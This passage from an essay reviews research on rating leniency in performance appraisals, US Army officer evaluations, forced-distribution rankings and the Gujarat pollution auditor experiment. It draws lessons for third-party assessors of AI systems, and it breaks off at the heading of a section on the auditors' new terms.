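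Ratings for administrative purposes, such as pay or promotion, averaged 0.25 standard deviations higher than ratings for research or development (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38). Random error widens the spread of ratings, so a real difference looks smaller in standard deviations. Jawahar and Williams corrected for this and put the difference at 0.32. The uncorrected figure is closer to what a reader of the ratings would see. At that figure, if ratings follow a bell curve and 10% of staff reach a given score when rated for research or development, about 15% would reach it when rated for pay or promotion.

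Three of the studies supplied 92% of the sample, so Jawahar and Williams gave every study equal weight. Weighting by size would have produced an uncorrected difference of 0.40, or 0.31 without the largest study. The results varied far more than chance would explain, and some of that variation followed a pattern. In some settings the effect may run the other way.

| Larger effect | Difference | Smaller effect | Difference |
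|---|---|---|---|
| Real workplaces | 0.41 | Laboratories | 0.09 |
| Raters from organizations | 0.50 | Student raters | 0.22 |
| Managers rating subordinates | 0.40 | Subordinates rating managers | 0.09 |
| Raters who watched people in person | 0.41 | Raters who watched videotapes | −0.04 |

Some of these groups are small, since only six studies took place in laboratories and only two used videotapes. But the pattern suggests that experiments on students understate how lenient working managers are when a colleague's pay is at stake. The design of the rating form made no clear difference. The effect was 0.34 on ordinary rating scales and 0.03 on scales that tie each score to a described behaviour, but only two studies used the second kind, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

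A change in the purpose of ratings can inflate them even if assessors' habits stay the same. Suppose an AI assessor's reports begin as private feedback to developers, and customers later start to require them before buying. If assessors behave like managers, their ratings will then rise. An analyst who looked only at the ratings would see inflation but would need to know when the purpose changed to explain it.

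Jawahar and Williams advise researchers who need accurate ratings to collect new ones solely for research. They have less advice for employers. A company could collect ratings "for research" and then use them to set pay, but Jawahar and Williams point out that this would be dishonest and would work at most once.

The pooled studies compare ratings with other ratings, so the higher ratings could be the accurate ones if managers take more care when pay is at stake. Kusterer and Sliwka (2022), in *Social Preferences and Rating Biases in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, ran an online experiment in which they knew each worker's true score. They asked 780 people to type out text from 100 hard-to-read images, ten to a page. Another 780 people each rated one of these workers after seeing the worker's results on one or four randomly chosen pages. The rating was supposed to equal the percentage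 of images the worker had typed correctly.

For some pairs, the worker earned a bonus of two cents per rating point. The experimenters paid the bonus, so a generous rating cost the rater nothing. They also paid some raters for accuracy, deducting more the further a rating was from the truth.

| Worker's bonus depends on rating | Rater paid for accuracy | Pages seen | True score | Rating | Spread of ratings (standard deviation) |
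|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | 42.6 | 43.2 | 25.3 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 20.7 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 42.8 | 51.5 | 25.2 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 42.4 | 46.7 | 23.5 |
| Yes | No | 4 | 42.7 | 50.4 | 23.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 42.3 | 45.6 | 21.1 |

Raters were accurate on average when no bonus was at stake. The bonus raised ratings by about 8 points, or a fifth. The rater and the person being rated were anonymous strangers who would never work together, so fear of an angry colleague cannot explain the increase. Raters were apparently being kind, so making an AI assessor financially independent of developers might reduce leniency without ending it.

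Kusterer and Sliwka explain the result with a simple model, in which a rater balances a wish to help the worker against a wish to be accurate. The best rating for such a rater is

rating = *m* + *s*(β + *b*) / (*a* + *k*).

Here *m* is the rater's honest estimate and *s* is how much the rater cares about the worker. The worker gains β in money and *b* in satisfaction from each extra point. The rater's own wish to be accurate is *a*, and *k* is the strength of any payment for accuracy. The second term is the leniency, which grows with the stakes and shrinks as accuracy matters more to the rater. Because *s* differs from rater to rater, a reader cannot correct for leniency by subtracting the same amount from every rating.

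In the experiment, ten undeserved points gave the worker 20 cents and cost a rater who was paid for accuracy about 4 cents on average. After Kusterer and Sliwka controlled for the results each rater had seen, this small penalty removed about two thirds of the extra leniency, though the estimate is imprecise. An employer can pay for accuracy only if someone eventually learns the true answer, and with AI safety that may take years or never happen.

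More information did not make raters less lenient. In the model, it improves the estimate *m* but does not change the second term. Raters who saw four pages gave average ratings only about a point lower than those who saw one, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra pages made ratings follow performance more closely and reduced errors about as much as paying for accuracy did. Giving AI assessors deeper access to a system may therefore help them tell good systems from bad ones but still leave their ratings too high.

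Better-informed raters also spread their ratings less, because they made fewer wild guesses. The model predicts a wider spread, because in it raters always make the best use of what they see and so differentiate more when they have better evidence. Kusterer and Sliwka warn against treating a wide spread as proof that a rater can tell good work from bad, and the same caution applies to entropy.

The model also wrongly predicts that the raters who care most about other people will be the most lenient when a bonus is at stake. Kusterer and Sliwka measured raters' generosity by having them divide money with a stranger, and found that the more generous raters gave no higher ratings than the others once bonuses depended on the ratings. The more generous raters also spent 28% longer on the task and made smaller errors. *Obliterating rating distortions*, an experiment in which 110 students rated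 two videotaped employees, likewise traced distorted ratings to the setting of the appraisal and found no effect of the rater's generosity. Choosing kinder or tougher assessors may therefore matter less than changing what depends on their reports.

### To whom the rater answers

Rater accountability means that raters must justify their ratings or face consequences if the ratings prove wrong. Its effect on leniency depends on who asks for the justification.

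In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance* (1995), Mero and Motowidlo asked 247 undergraduates to play a manager. In two sessions over two weeks, the students worked through office paperwork and watched videotaped scenes of four simulated subordinates. Mero and Motowidlo set each subordinate's true performance by varying the mix of good and bad scenes. Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing rated more accurately than those who did not.

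In another condition, the experimenters told students that the subordinates' earlier ratings had been too low. Students who had to justify their ratings then gave higher ones than students who did not. Both groups had heard the same hint, so having to justify their ratings seems to have made students more responsive to it.

Pressure can also lower ratings. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance, and half learned that a supervisor had already rated the interviewer badly. Those who knew this and were accountable for their ratings gave lower ratings than the others, and the overall level of their ratings was less accurate.

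*Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's explanation that people who know what their audience thinks move towards that view, which is the easiest way to avoid an argument. Those who don't know have to prepare for any objection, so they examine the evidence more carefully. The accuracy gain in Mero and Motowidlo's experiment fits this account, but the experiment with 191 women offers less support. Its researchers expected accountable raters who did not know the supervisor's view to think in more complex ways, but found no sign that they did.

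Tetlock's account also explains why raters tend to give higher ratings when they have to face the person they rate. They can guess that person's view, since few people hope for a low rating and many think their work is better than it is. A manager who gives a low rating has to defend it in a difficult conversation and then keep working with someone who resents it. Professors had a similar reason to write kinder letters when students could read them. Raters who answer to a neutral superior can't guess what view to cater to, so the safest way to prepare for questions is to have good evidence.

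AI assessors often know their audience's view in advance. This does not force them to agree, since METR knew Anthropic's conclusion when it reviewed the risk report in May and still criticized the evidence. But the experiments suggest that it may help to have assessors record their own judgement before they read the developer's.

The people rated do not always want leniency for everyone. *Why Do Performance Evaluations Become Biased*, a summary of research by Jasmijn Bol and co-authors, describes an experiment on the effect of letting employees see each other's results. A manager can give weak and strong staff nearly the same rating without upsetting the strong ones, unless they can see each other's results. Managers in the experiment separated good from bad performance more clearly only when results were visible and the managers also had accurate information to defend a low rating. A developer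 with a good safety record might likewise object to an attestation that reads just like a weaker rival's, if both are public.

Bol also found that employees who received lenient ratings went on to perform better, perhaps because they felt fairly treated, while those whose managers bunched ratings together performed worse. Ratings that are too high may therefore harm an employer less than ratings that are too similar. But the benefit of leniency comes from motivating the person rated, whereas a customer reads an AI attestation to find out whether the system is safe now.

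### Marking to a common standard

School-leaving exams in the German state of Hesse provide a large test of accountability outside the laboratory. Students take three written exams and two oral ones, and the results help decide who gets into university. Until 2006, teachers proposed questions for their own school's written exams and the state ministry chose among them. From the 2006–07 school year, the ministry set the same written exams for every school and issued marking guidelines. Teachers still marked their own students, but against a standard that others could check. The oral exams stayed local, so researchers could use them as a comparison.

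Puhani and Yang (2019), in *Does Increased Teacher Accountability Decrease Leniency in Grading?*, analyzed 364,445 results from 72,889 students. After the reform, average written marks changed by an estimated −0.006 standard deviations relative to oral marks, far too small a change to distinguish from zero. But the gap in written marks between stronger and weaker schools grew by about 25%, from roughly a fifth of a standard deviation to just over a quarter.

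The likely reason is that teachers had been marking students against their own classmates. Teachers in weak schools had to be lenient to give any top grades, while those in strong schools could be strict. A common standard reduced both the leniency and the strictness, so the average did not change but marks became easier to compare between schools. Anyone who looked only at the average would have concluded that the reform did nothing.

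One reason for caution is that Puhani and Yang had data for only one year before the reform. Another is that they classed schools as stronger or weaker by their written marks after it, so a school that happened to do well in those years was more likely to count as strong, which by itself would widen the later gap. They also have evidence from subjects in which a teacher from another school marked the written papers as well, and the student received the average of the two marks. The gap between strong and weak schools was larger in those subjects too, by about the same amount. This second marking resembles a back-check, an independent repeat of part of a rater's work.

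Some leniency may have moved from written to oral marks, which had no guidelines. Puhani and Yang found tentative signs that the gap in oral marks shrank after the reform, possibly because teachers in weaker schools were making up for lost written marks. Written marks also rose slightly in later years, so a common standard may not stop inflation, although better teaching or harder work could explain the rise. If an AI standard covered test results but left the written summary to the assessor's discretion, leniency could similarly move into the summary.

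### How a calibration panel works

A calibration panel compares and adjusts several raters' judgements before they become final. In emergency medicine, faculty members sometimes write a letter together from the start, but a company's panel usually reviews ratings that managers have already proposed. The University of California, Davis advises its managers to hold the calibration meeting after they have drafted an appraisal and before the employee sees it, so that nobody has to take back a promised rating.

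*How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias* (Grabner, Künneke and Moers, 2020) describes how a large auditing, tax and consulting firm rates its employees. Every employee has a supervisor, usually at least two ranks higher. During the year, project leaders rate the employees who work on their projects. About half the time, the project leader is someone other than the employee's supervisor. At the end of the year, the supervisor collects these ratings, meets the employee, and proposes an overall rating from 1 to 5.

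The supervisors in an office then meet with the firm's partners. Each supervisor presents their employees and argues for the proposed ratings. The others can compare these with the employees' project ratings and hours worked, and some have worked with the employees themselves. The panel agrees on a final rating for each employee, which affects pay and bonuses, and picks candidates for promotion. When it has finished with the junior staff, their supervisors leave the room and the remaining members rate the supervisors. Each supervisor is therefore rated by people who have just heard them defend their proposed ratings.

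With a calibration panel, a manager who would otherwise have to satisfy only the employee must also persuade colleagues who have other evidence. That evidence may matter more than the number of people on the panel. Kusterer and Sliwka cite a laboratory experiment by Ockenfels and colleagues in which groups with several separate pieces of evidence bunched their ratings less than a single rater with one piece, but so did a single rater with several pieces. A panel of AI assessors who had all read the same documents from the developer might therefore add little.

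### What panels change

Demeré, Sedatole and Woods studied the records of a large multinational company for *The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems* (2019). The company's panels consisted mostly of managers one level above the supervisors who had proposed the ratings. The panels first agreed what each rating should mean, then reviewed everyone who shared a bonus pool. The researchers report in Strategic Finance's *Employee Appraisals and the Calibration Process* that the panels changed about one rating in four over three years, and that about 80% of the changes were downward. The cuts were also larger than the increases.

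The panels mostly lowered ratings from supervisors who rated above the average and raised those from supervisors who rated below it. This made ratings more consistent between supervisors and reduced leniency, but it also moved the final ratings closer to the middle. Demeré and colleagues consider this a drawback because it makes the best employees harder to pick out for promotion.

Some of that crowding may be harmless. Suppose two supervisors each have one weak, one average and one strong employee. The strict supervisor rates them 2, 3 and 4, and the lenient one rates them 3, 4 and 5. A reader who sees a 4 can't tell whether the employee is average or strong. If a panel takes a point off each of the lenient supervisor's ratings, both teams have 2, 3 and 4. The entropy of the ratings falls from 1.92 bits to 1.58, but the information they carry about the employees rises from 0.92 bits to 1.58,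 because each rating now matches one level of performance. Crowding does harm when a panel gives the same rating to people whose performance differs, and a reader can't distinguish harmful from harmless crowding by the spread of ratings alone.

Supervisors partly learned from the panels. They tended to give a lower rating the next year to an employee whose rating the panel had lowered, and a higher one to an employee whose rating it had raised. In *Why Managers Shouldn’t Have the Final Say in Performance Reviews*, however, Demeré and colleagues report that supervisors carried over only part of a downward change. Some of the old leniency might therefore return if a company stopped holding the panels.

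The researchers also surveyed the company's employees. The higher performers mostly thought the system was fair, while the lower performers complained of favouritism. Managers took this as a sign that the system was working, since they wanted above all to keep their best people. But people with good ratings would probably call almost any system fair, so the survey is weak evidence of whether the panels were accurate.

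Grabner and colleagues looked at what happened to 952 supervisors at the services firm from 2010 to 2012. In a given year, the panel only lowered ratings for 23% of the supervisors who had proposed any, and only raised them for 4%. Supervisors whose proposals the panel cut by more than the average received lower ratings themselves, and were 13% more likely to get a 3 or less out of 5. The firm encouraged supervisors to submit proposals before the meeting but did not require it. The few who submitted them only for their best people were 37% more likely to get a 3 or less.

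Supervisors who spread their ratings more widely were more likely to be promoted. Moving from the bottom quarter of supervisors to the top quarter on this measure raised the chance by about 28%. One partner told the researchers that "it is striking when a supervisor only has good subordinates". Supervisors who had received large cuts to their ratings were also about half as likely to receive them again the next year. They may have learned from the cuts, but unusually high ratings often move closer to normal the next year anyway. Grabner and colleagues had only three years of data, which was too little to test how supervisors change over time.

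Grabner and colleagues found that supervisors got better ratings when their subordinates did, even after allowing for the supervisor's own work, which gives supervisors a reason to inflate their subordinates' ratings. Rewarding supervisors for a wide spread of ratings instead tempts them to fake one. Grabner and colleagues think this would be hard, because someone has to receive the low ratings and the supervisor has to defend them. But an ambitious supervisor might still rate an employee lower than they deserve. A wide spread can also come from error, as it did when Kusterer and Sliwka's poorly informed raters guessed badly.

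### Whose ratings escape

Panels depend on the knowledge of the supervisors whose ratings they are supposed to check. Demeré and colleagues found that panels were less likely to change a rating when the employee worked several levels below the panel's members. This is sensible if only the supervisor has seen the work, but it means that panels intervene least where they are least able to catch a mistake. A panel of AI assessors would have the same problem if only one of them had had access to the system.

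Supervisors can exploit this dependence. Bol, De Aguiar and Lill (2025), in *Calibration in the Performance Evaluation Process*, studied 737 employees and 114 supervisors at a company whose panels included the supervisors themselves. The supervisors shared information selectively, which left the panels with less of it. Panels made fewer changes to the ratings of supervisors who could more easily avoid scrutiny or defend their ratings, and those supervisors' employees ended up with higher ratings than others who had performed equally well.

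Influence was one such advantage. According to Bol's summary, panels usually changed more ratings when members knew more about each other's employees, but this effect was weaker for influential supervisors' ratings. Colleagues may have known that a rating was too high and chosen to say nothing. Supervisors also did better if they had informal allies, for example from the same department. An earlier version of the study, *Peer-Level Calibration of Performance Evaluation Ratings* (2019), warns companies not to overestimate the accuracy of ratings that have been through a panel.

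The records don't show whether a panel accepted a rating because the supervisor knew best or because nobody wanted an argument. The difference matters most when a company also sets a forced distribution, which limits the share of top ratings. If influential supervisors keep the top ratings they gave, the panel has to lower the ratings of other supervisors' staff. The final ratings can then match the company's target exactly without being any more accurate for individual employees.

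Bol's summary recommends adding senior managers to panels made up of supervisors, training members with shared examples of what each rating means, and having the personnel department look for suspicious patterns in the changes. Each measure relies on an employer with authority over every rater on the panel. At the services firm, the partners could mark down a supervisor who exaggerated. AI assessors work for separate organizations and sometimes compete for the same developers' business, so a panel of them would need another source for that authority, such as a regulator or the customers who read their reports.

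## Limits on top ratings: US Army officer reports and company rankings

Calibration panels work best when one employer has authority over every rater. The US Army has that authority, and since 1997 it has used a blunter method than panels, limiting how often an officer may give the top mark. An immediate supervisor and a more senior officer, called the senior rater, usually rate each officer. Boards at headquarters then read each officer's reports from several years and decide whom to promote.

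The Army tried other designs first. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Subtle Art of Evaluation* describes the form in use in 1947, which had 24 questions. For each one, the supervisor had to pick the statements that described the officer most and least well, which made it hard to praise everything. The Army adopted new forms later, including ones in 1979, 1997 and 2014. According to the military news site DefenceTalk, George Piccirilli, who headed the Army's evaluations division, told reporters that the 2014 redesign was the first in the form's history not prompted by inflated ratings.

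New questions and scales did not change the raters' incentives. As with letters about medical students, a senior rater who marks honestly while others are generous disadvantages their own officers.

The U.S. Army's 1997 regulation changed that incentive. Senior raters now had to limit the top mark, then called "above center of mass", to fewer than half of the officers at each grade. Headquarters also began printing its own label over the senior rater's mark "to control inflation and maintain senior rater accountability".

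### How the Army enforces the limit

The limit is still in force, though the marks have new names. Under the U.S. Army's *Evaluation Reporting System* (2025), a senior rater gives most officers one of four marks: "Most Qualified", "Highly Qualified", "Qualified" or "Not Qualified". The Army wants the top mark to identify roughly the best third, but it enforces only a limit of just under half. Colonels and senior sergeants have tighter limits.

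| People rated | Top mark | Limit on its share | Rule for a new senior rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers up to lieutenant colonel | Most Qualified | Under 50% | One of the first four reports |
| Colonels | Multi-Star Potential | Under 24%, and under 50% together with the next mark down | Starts with a credit of five lower marks |
| Staff sergeants and above | Most Qualified | At most 24% | One of the first eight reports |

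Headquarters keeps a running record, called a profile, of the marks that each senior rater has given at each rank. Senior raters keep the same profile when they change jobs, and a summary of it can go into their personnel files. When a report with a top mark arrives, headquarters calculates what share of the profile's marks would then be top marks. If the share reaches 50%, the report gets a "Highly Qualified" label but still counts as a top mark in the profile unless someone resolves the problem, which the Army calls a misfire.

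Suppose a senior rater has given four top marks in nine reports. A top mark on the tenth would make five in ten, so headquarters would downgrade it. The downgraded mark would still count toward the senior rater's total, so the next two officers would have to get lower marks before another top mark could stand, because six in eleven and six in twelve are also too many. If the tenth officer had received a lower mark, the eleventh could have had a top one. Exaggerating therefore does not help the officer being rated, and it leaves fewer top marks for others who might have earned them.

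The order in which reports arrive can decide an officer's label. Suppose a senior rater who has given four top marks in nine reports submits one more top mark and one lower mark. The top mark stands if it arrives second, making five in eleven, but not if it arrives first, making five in ten. The Army advises senior raters to keep a "cushion" of unused top marks, and it does not accept appeals on the grounds that reports arrived in the wrong order.

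Officers' immediate supervisors now have profiles too. To restart a profile for one grade, a supervisor needs at least six processed reports, a misfire and written permission from a two-star general. The old totals remain visible after the restart.

The share of top labels cannot rise above the limit, so the distribution of labels no longer shows whether senior raters have become more honest. Piccirilli's remark suggests that the cap had controlled inflation until the 2014 redesign, though he was describing a system that his own division ran. A better test is whether the marks still carry information. Evans, Bae and Roy (2017) analyzed promotion results and found that officers' evaluation percentiles were the best indicator of whether the Army promoted them. The marks probably also became more important as the Army shrank, since the promotion rate for lieutenant colonels fell from over 91%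 in 2006 to 60.2% in 2016. Promotion boards evidently rely on the marks, but this does not prove that the marks identify the best officers.

A limit on one part of a report may push leniency into another, as may have happened with oral exams in Hesse. The Army does not limit praise in written comments, and its training slides urge senior raters to use both the comments and the top mark to identify their best people. The 1997 profiles also covered only senior raters. The U.S. Army's *Officer Evaluation Report System Review* (2012) lists weak rater accountability among the old system's faults, and the 2014 form extended profiles to immediate supervisors.

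### Reading a mark against the rater's history

The Marine Corps compares each mark with the others that the same rater has given. If one rater's marks average 4 out of 5 and another's average 3, a 4 is high only from the second. The Army similarly shows an immediate supervisor's past ratings on each report the supervisor writes about a senior sergeant.

This comparison corrects for steady leniency, because a rater who adds a point to every mark also adds a point to the average. It works less well against inflation. If a rater has written ten reports averaging 3 and then gives five people a 4 for the same quality of work, the average rises only to 3.33, so all five still look better than average. The rater can keep raising marks this way until they reach the top of the scale. The comparison is also uninformative for people whose rater is new or gives everyone the same mark. But it lets a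 rater with three excellent people at once give all of them a high mark, which a cap might prevent.

The Air Force tried a quota on top ratings in the 1970s and withdrew it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the service has adopted, adjusted and abandoned more than half a dozen evaluation systems. It made these changes partly because it wanted to retain its people and needed ratings they would accept. A quota makes both harder, because many good officers learn each year that they have missed the top group. A cap therefore needs an authority that will keep it when the people rated object. CORD's guidelines for letter writers are not enforced, so it has never had to defend a cap against such objections.

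### Why rationed praise is easier to believe

If a rater can praise everyone without losing anything, readers have little reason to believe the praise. A limit on top ratings helps because praising one person then means passing over another. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) works out when this trade-off makes a biased rater believable. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can verify it.

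In one of their examples, a professor recommends two students to an employer. Each student's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The employer wants to hire only students whose quality is above 0.6. The professor wants both to get jobs, but gains more when a better student is hired.

If the professor assesses the students separately, both get glowing letters whatever their quality. The employer learns nothing, expects each student to have a quality of 0.5, and hires neither. If the professor instead has to name the better student, the employer hires that one, because the better of two such students has an average quality of 2/3 and the other 1/3. The professor can't gain by lying, since swapping the names would still produce only one job and give it to the weaker student. The employer can therefore believe the ranking, even though the professor is as biased as before.

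The ranking doesn't show whether either student is good enough. In 36% of pairs, both students fall below 0.6 and the employer hires someone unsuitable. In another 16%, both are above 0.6 and the employer turns away a good candidate.

The number of people who can share the top rating also matters. With three students, a full ranking would imply average qualities of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the employer would hire only the best. If the professor instead names the top two without ranking them, their average quality is 5/8 and the employer hires both. In a very large class, the professor could put 80% of students in the top group. Their average quality would be 0.6, just enough for the employer to hire them all, although only 40% of the class is above that mark. A loose cap can therefore benefit raters and the people they rate while helping those who rely on the ratings very little.

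The argument depends on what the rater wants. A professor who doesn't care which student succeeds has no reason to lie about the order, but also no reason to get it right. For the ranking to be reliable, the two students must also look similar to the employer beforehand and matter about equally to the professor. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that small differences don't make a ranking unreliable, but larger ones can. For example, a professor may rank a favourite first regardless of merit. If the employer also interviews candidates, the professor may rank the weaker student first because the stronger one is likely to get a job anyway.

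The ranking must also be public if several employers use it. A professor who writes privately to five employers can call a different student the best each time. The Army prevents this by keeping a single central profile for each senior rater.

A ranking also cannot reveal a quality that everyone in the group shares. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's example, a stock analyst's complete ranking of many stocks can show how each compares with the rest, but not whether the whole market will fall. A ranking of AI systems would likewise not reveal a flaw common to all of them.

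The Army partly avoids this problem because it limits only the top marks. Senior raters can still use "Not Qualified" for any officer who performs below most others and whom they would not keep in the service. But for senior sergeants, the Army defines "Met Standard" partly by comparison with the majority of those the supervisor rates. In a poor unit, a sergeant could match the majority without being good enough.

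### Small groups and taking turns

Rankings are more precise in large groups. For students like those in the example, the better of two has an average quality of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.24, while the student ranked tenth out of 99 has an average of 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.03.

A senior rater may have only a few officers at one rank. Suppose that a third of all officers deserve the top mark and that chance decides where they serve. A senior rater with five officers can give at most two top marks, but in 21% of such groups three or more officers deserve one. With fifteen officers the limit is seven, and eight or more deserve a top mark in only 9% of groups. The problem is more common for new senior raters, who can give only one top mark in their first four reports. In 41% of groups of four, at least two officers deserve one.

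The profile eases this problem over time because it covers years of reports, so a senior rater who has given few top ratings can later give more to an unusually good group. Even so, simulations in *Simulation-based analysis and optimization of the United States Army performance appraisal system* (Evans, 2018) showed that cutting the average number of subordinates per rater from fifteen to five increased the number of misidentified people by almost 60%. Evans and Bae built a similar model with Army data in *US Army performance appraisal policy analysis* and found that better settings could reduce the number of officers who receive too few good evaluations for their performance by as much as 24%.

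One remedy is to give each senior rater more officers, but the rater would then know each officer less well. The Army forbids "pooling", in which a unit protects a favoured group by moving the senior rating up to someone too remote to know the officers. Instead, senior raters must state how many officers of the same rank they currently rate, and boards can give less weight to a mark from a small group.

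Senior raters may also rotate the top mark among their officers, because an officer who faces a promotion board this year needs it more than one who has just been promoted. Critics of the 1997 system complained that many senior raters planned when each officer would get a top mark instead of giving it to the most deserving. Such differences in need between candidates weaken Chakraborty and Harbaugh's argument.

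A cap can prevent ratings from crowding at the top, but it can't make a rater choose the right people. A senior rater with three officers could give each of them the top mark every third year and stay within the limit. Only a third of the marks would be top marks, and their entropy would be high, at 0.92 bits, but a reader still couldn't tell from them which officer was best.

The Strategy Bridge's *Talent Management in the Army* raises a different objection, that the Army forces senior raters to class officers as above or below average because of a faulty assumption about human performance. Across the whole Army, at most half of officers can be better than the middle-ranked officer, whatever the shape of the distribution. The objection is stronger within one unit, where most officers may be excellent, or where those on either side of the line may barely differ. *Rater Reactions to Forced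 Distribution Rating Systems* (Bull, Schleicher and Green, 2008) reports two experiments in which raters considered a forced distribution harder to use and less fair than an ordinary scale, especially when the people they rated performed alike.

### Company rankings, effort and sabotage

Companies have often gone further than the Army by requiring low ratings as well as limiting high ones. General Electric told managers to place 20% of staff in the top group, 70% in the middle and 10% at the bottom. Such rules are supposed to identify the best people and make everyone work harder.

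*Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (Berger, Harbring and Sliwka, 2013) reports an experiment that tested this, which Berger's doctoral thesis describes in detail. In the main version, 256 people worked in groups of one supervisor and three workers. The workers repeatedly counted the sevens in blocks of random numbers. After each round, the supervisor saw every worker's results and rated each worker from 1 (best) to 5. A 1 earned the worker a €10 bonus and a 5 earned nothing. The supervisor earned money from the group's output and did not pay for the bonuses.

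Supervisors who could rate freely gave a 1 or a 2 in 82% of cases. Supervisors under the forced distribution had to give one worker a 1 or 2, another a 3, and the third a 4 or 5. Groups under this rule produced about 5% more than groups with free ratings in the first eight rounds. The advantage was almost 9% among groups that kept the same rule for another eight rounds, and about 12% in a separate version in which supervisors paid half the cost of the bonuses.

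When supervisors who were free to choose their ratings gave more varied ones, their groups also tended to produce more in the next round. Among these supervisors, those the researchers classed as altruistic gave their groups between €3 and €4 more in bonuses per round than those classed as selfish. Under the forced distribution, the supervisor's generosity made no clear difference. The result under free choice differs from Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment, in which more generous raters were no more lenient.

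The effect also depended on which rating system a group had used before. For two rounds, groups that switched to the forced distribution after eight rounds of free rating produced more than groups that kept free rating, but then they produced slightly less. Workers who were used to high bonuses may have resented losing them. Groups that switched from the forced distribution to free rating produced about 7% more than groups that had never had a forced distribution. Their supervisors continued to distinguish between workers, so a temporary cap might have lasting benefits.

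The workers in these versions could not affect each other's output. In another version, a worker could freeze a colleague's screen for 20 seconds by giving up three seconds of their own time. Under the forced distribution, workers did this about eight times per group in each round, twice as often as under free rating. Groups under the forced distribution produced 33 points per round on average, about a third less than free-rating groups that could also freeze screens.

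The experiment is better evidence about effort than about honest assessment. Supervisors saw the workers' exact results, so they could easily rank them. Safety is much harder to observe, so an assessor might sort AI systems into the required categories almost at random.

### When people have to work together

A forced distribution can damage teamwork even if nobody can sabotage a colleague. In *Forced distribution rating systems and team collaboration*, Loberg, Nüesch and Foege (2021) ran three experiments, each with 20 teams of three workers and a supervisor. In the first two, the workers sorted cards into sequences and the supervisor divided €45 among them after every round. Some supervisors could divide the money freely, while others had to give one worker €30, another €15 and the third nothing.

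| Task | Measure | Free choice | Forced distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cards alone | Seconds to finish | 313.9 | 273.9 |
| Sorting cards as a team | Seconds to finish | 395.2 | 471.6 |
| Answering questions with shared clues | Average error | 8.1% | 20.6% |

The forced distribution made individuals about 13% faster and teams about 19% slower. In the third experiment, workers had to estimate figures such as Brazil's population. Each worker had a different clue, and they needed all the clues for the exact answer. They could share clues in a chat hidden from the supervisor. Under the forced distribution they made 5.2 task-relevant statements per round, compared with 8.2 when the supervisor could divide the money freely. Small talk did not clearly fall, which suggests that workers were specifically withholding useful information.

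Workers also considered the forced distribution less fair in both team experiments, but the difference was not clear when they worked alone. In the card-sorting team, the supervisor could time the whole group but could not measure each person's contribution, so a rule that gave one member €30 and another nothing was bound to seem arbitrary. When these supervisors could choose freely, 58% of their payments were exactly equal shares. Equal ratings may be the most accurate ones available when a rater can't separate the contributions.

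Evidence from real companies is scarcer, because a company that changes its rating system rarely keeps a comparable group on the old one. Pull and Glökler (2020) conducted a field study and warn companies that forced distributions might make employees less cooperative.

Some companies use the rankings to decide whom to dismiss. In 2005, Scullen, Bergey and Aiman-Smith simulated companies that fired their lowest-rated workers every year for 30 years and replaced them with new applicants. They varied how many workers the companies fired, how reliable the ratings were and how well the companies chose replacements. Newswise reports that the workforce's average potential typically improved by about 16% a year in the first two years, but by only 2% in the sixth year and 1% in the tenth. It stopped improving after the twentieth year. The gains probably faded because, once the weakest workers had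 gone, a new applicant was less likely to be better than the person dismissed.

The largest total gain, 48%, came when companies fired the most people and had reliable ratings. The simulation does not show that a forced distribution makes ratings more accurate, because the improvement came from replacing workers and the reliability of the ratings was an input. Scullen also noted that the research could not show how such a system affects morale or productivity.

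## Auditors paid by the firms they audit: the Gujarat pollution experiment

The Army employs all its raters, so it can limit what they write. Commercial auditors, like AI assessors paid by developers, depend on clients who can hire someone else next year. It is usually hard to tell how much this dependence distorts their reports, because nobody repeats an ordinary audit to check it.

Pollution is easier to check because a second team can return to the same chimney and measure again. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, in which researchers sent second teams to repeat auditors' measurements and also changed the terms on which the auditors worked.

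### How plants bought their audits

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. In 1995 farmers sued the state for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In response, the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler chimney, and send their report to both the plant and the regulator.

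The court foresaw a conflict of interest and added safeguards. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. But the plant still chose the auditor and negotiated the fee. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (then roughly $480). Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

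The regulator distrusted the reports and gave them little more than a formal review. Manufacturers went to court to end the scheme, complaining that the regulator had never used the audits. A Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016) recounts that the High Court ruled against the manufacturers in 2010 and told the regulator not to let the data "collect dust in the archives".

### Readings just under the limit

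Near the end of the experiment, engineers from independent colleges visited a sample of plants still under the old system and measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors had. The auditors did not expect these visits, called back-checks.

The legal limit for suspended particles in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of that limit, and only 7% above it. In the back-checks, 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were over the limit.

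The back-check readings did not crowd just under the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if plants had cleaned up only as much as the law required, or if the government had set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet, so neither innocent explanation accounts for the crowding. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Writing down a number slightly under the limit apparently cost less than measuring a very low one, so the auditors hid good performance as well as bad.

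This is strong evidence of leniency and compression, but not of inflation. Reported pollution under the old system stayed roughly level over the two years. The audit scheme was already 13 years old when the experiment began, so the study cannot show whether auditors reported more honestly in the scheme's early years.

### The new terms

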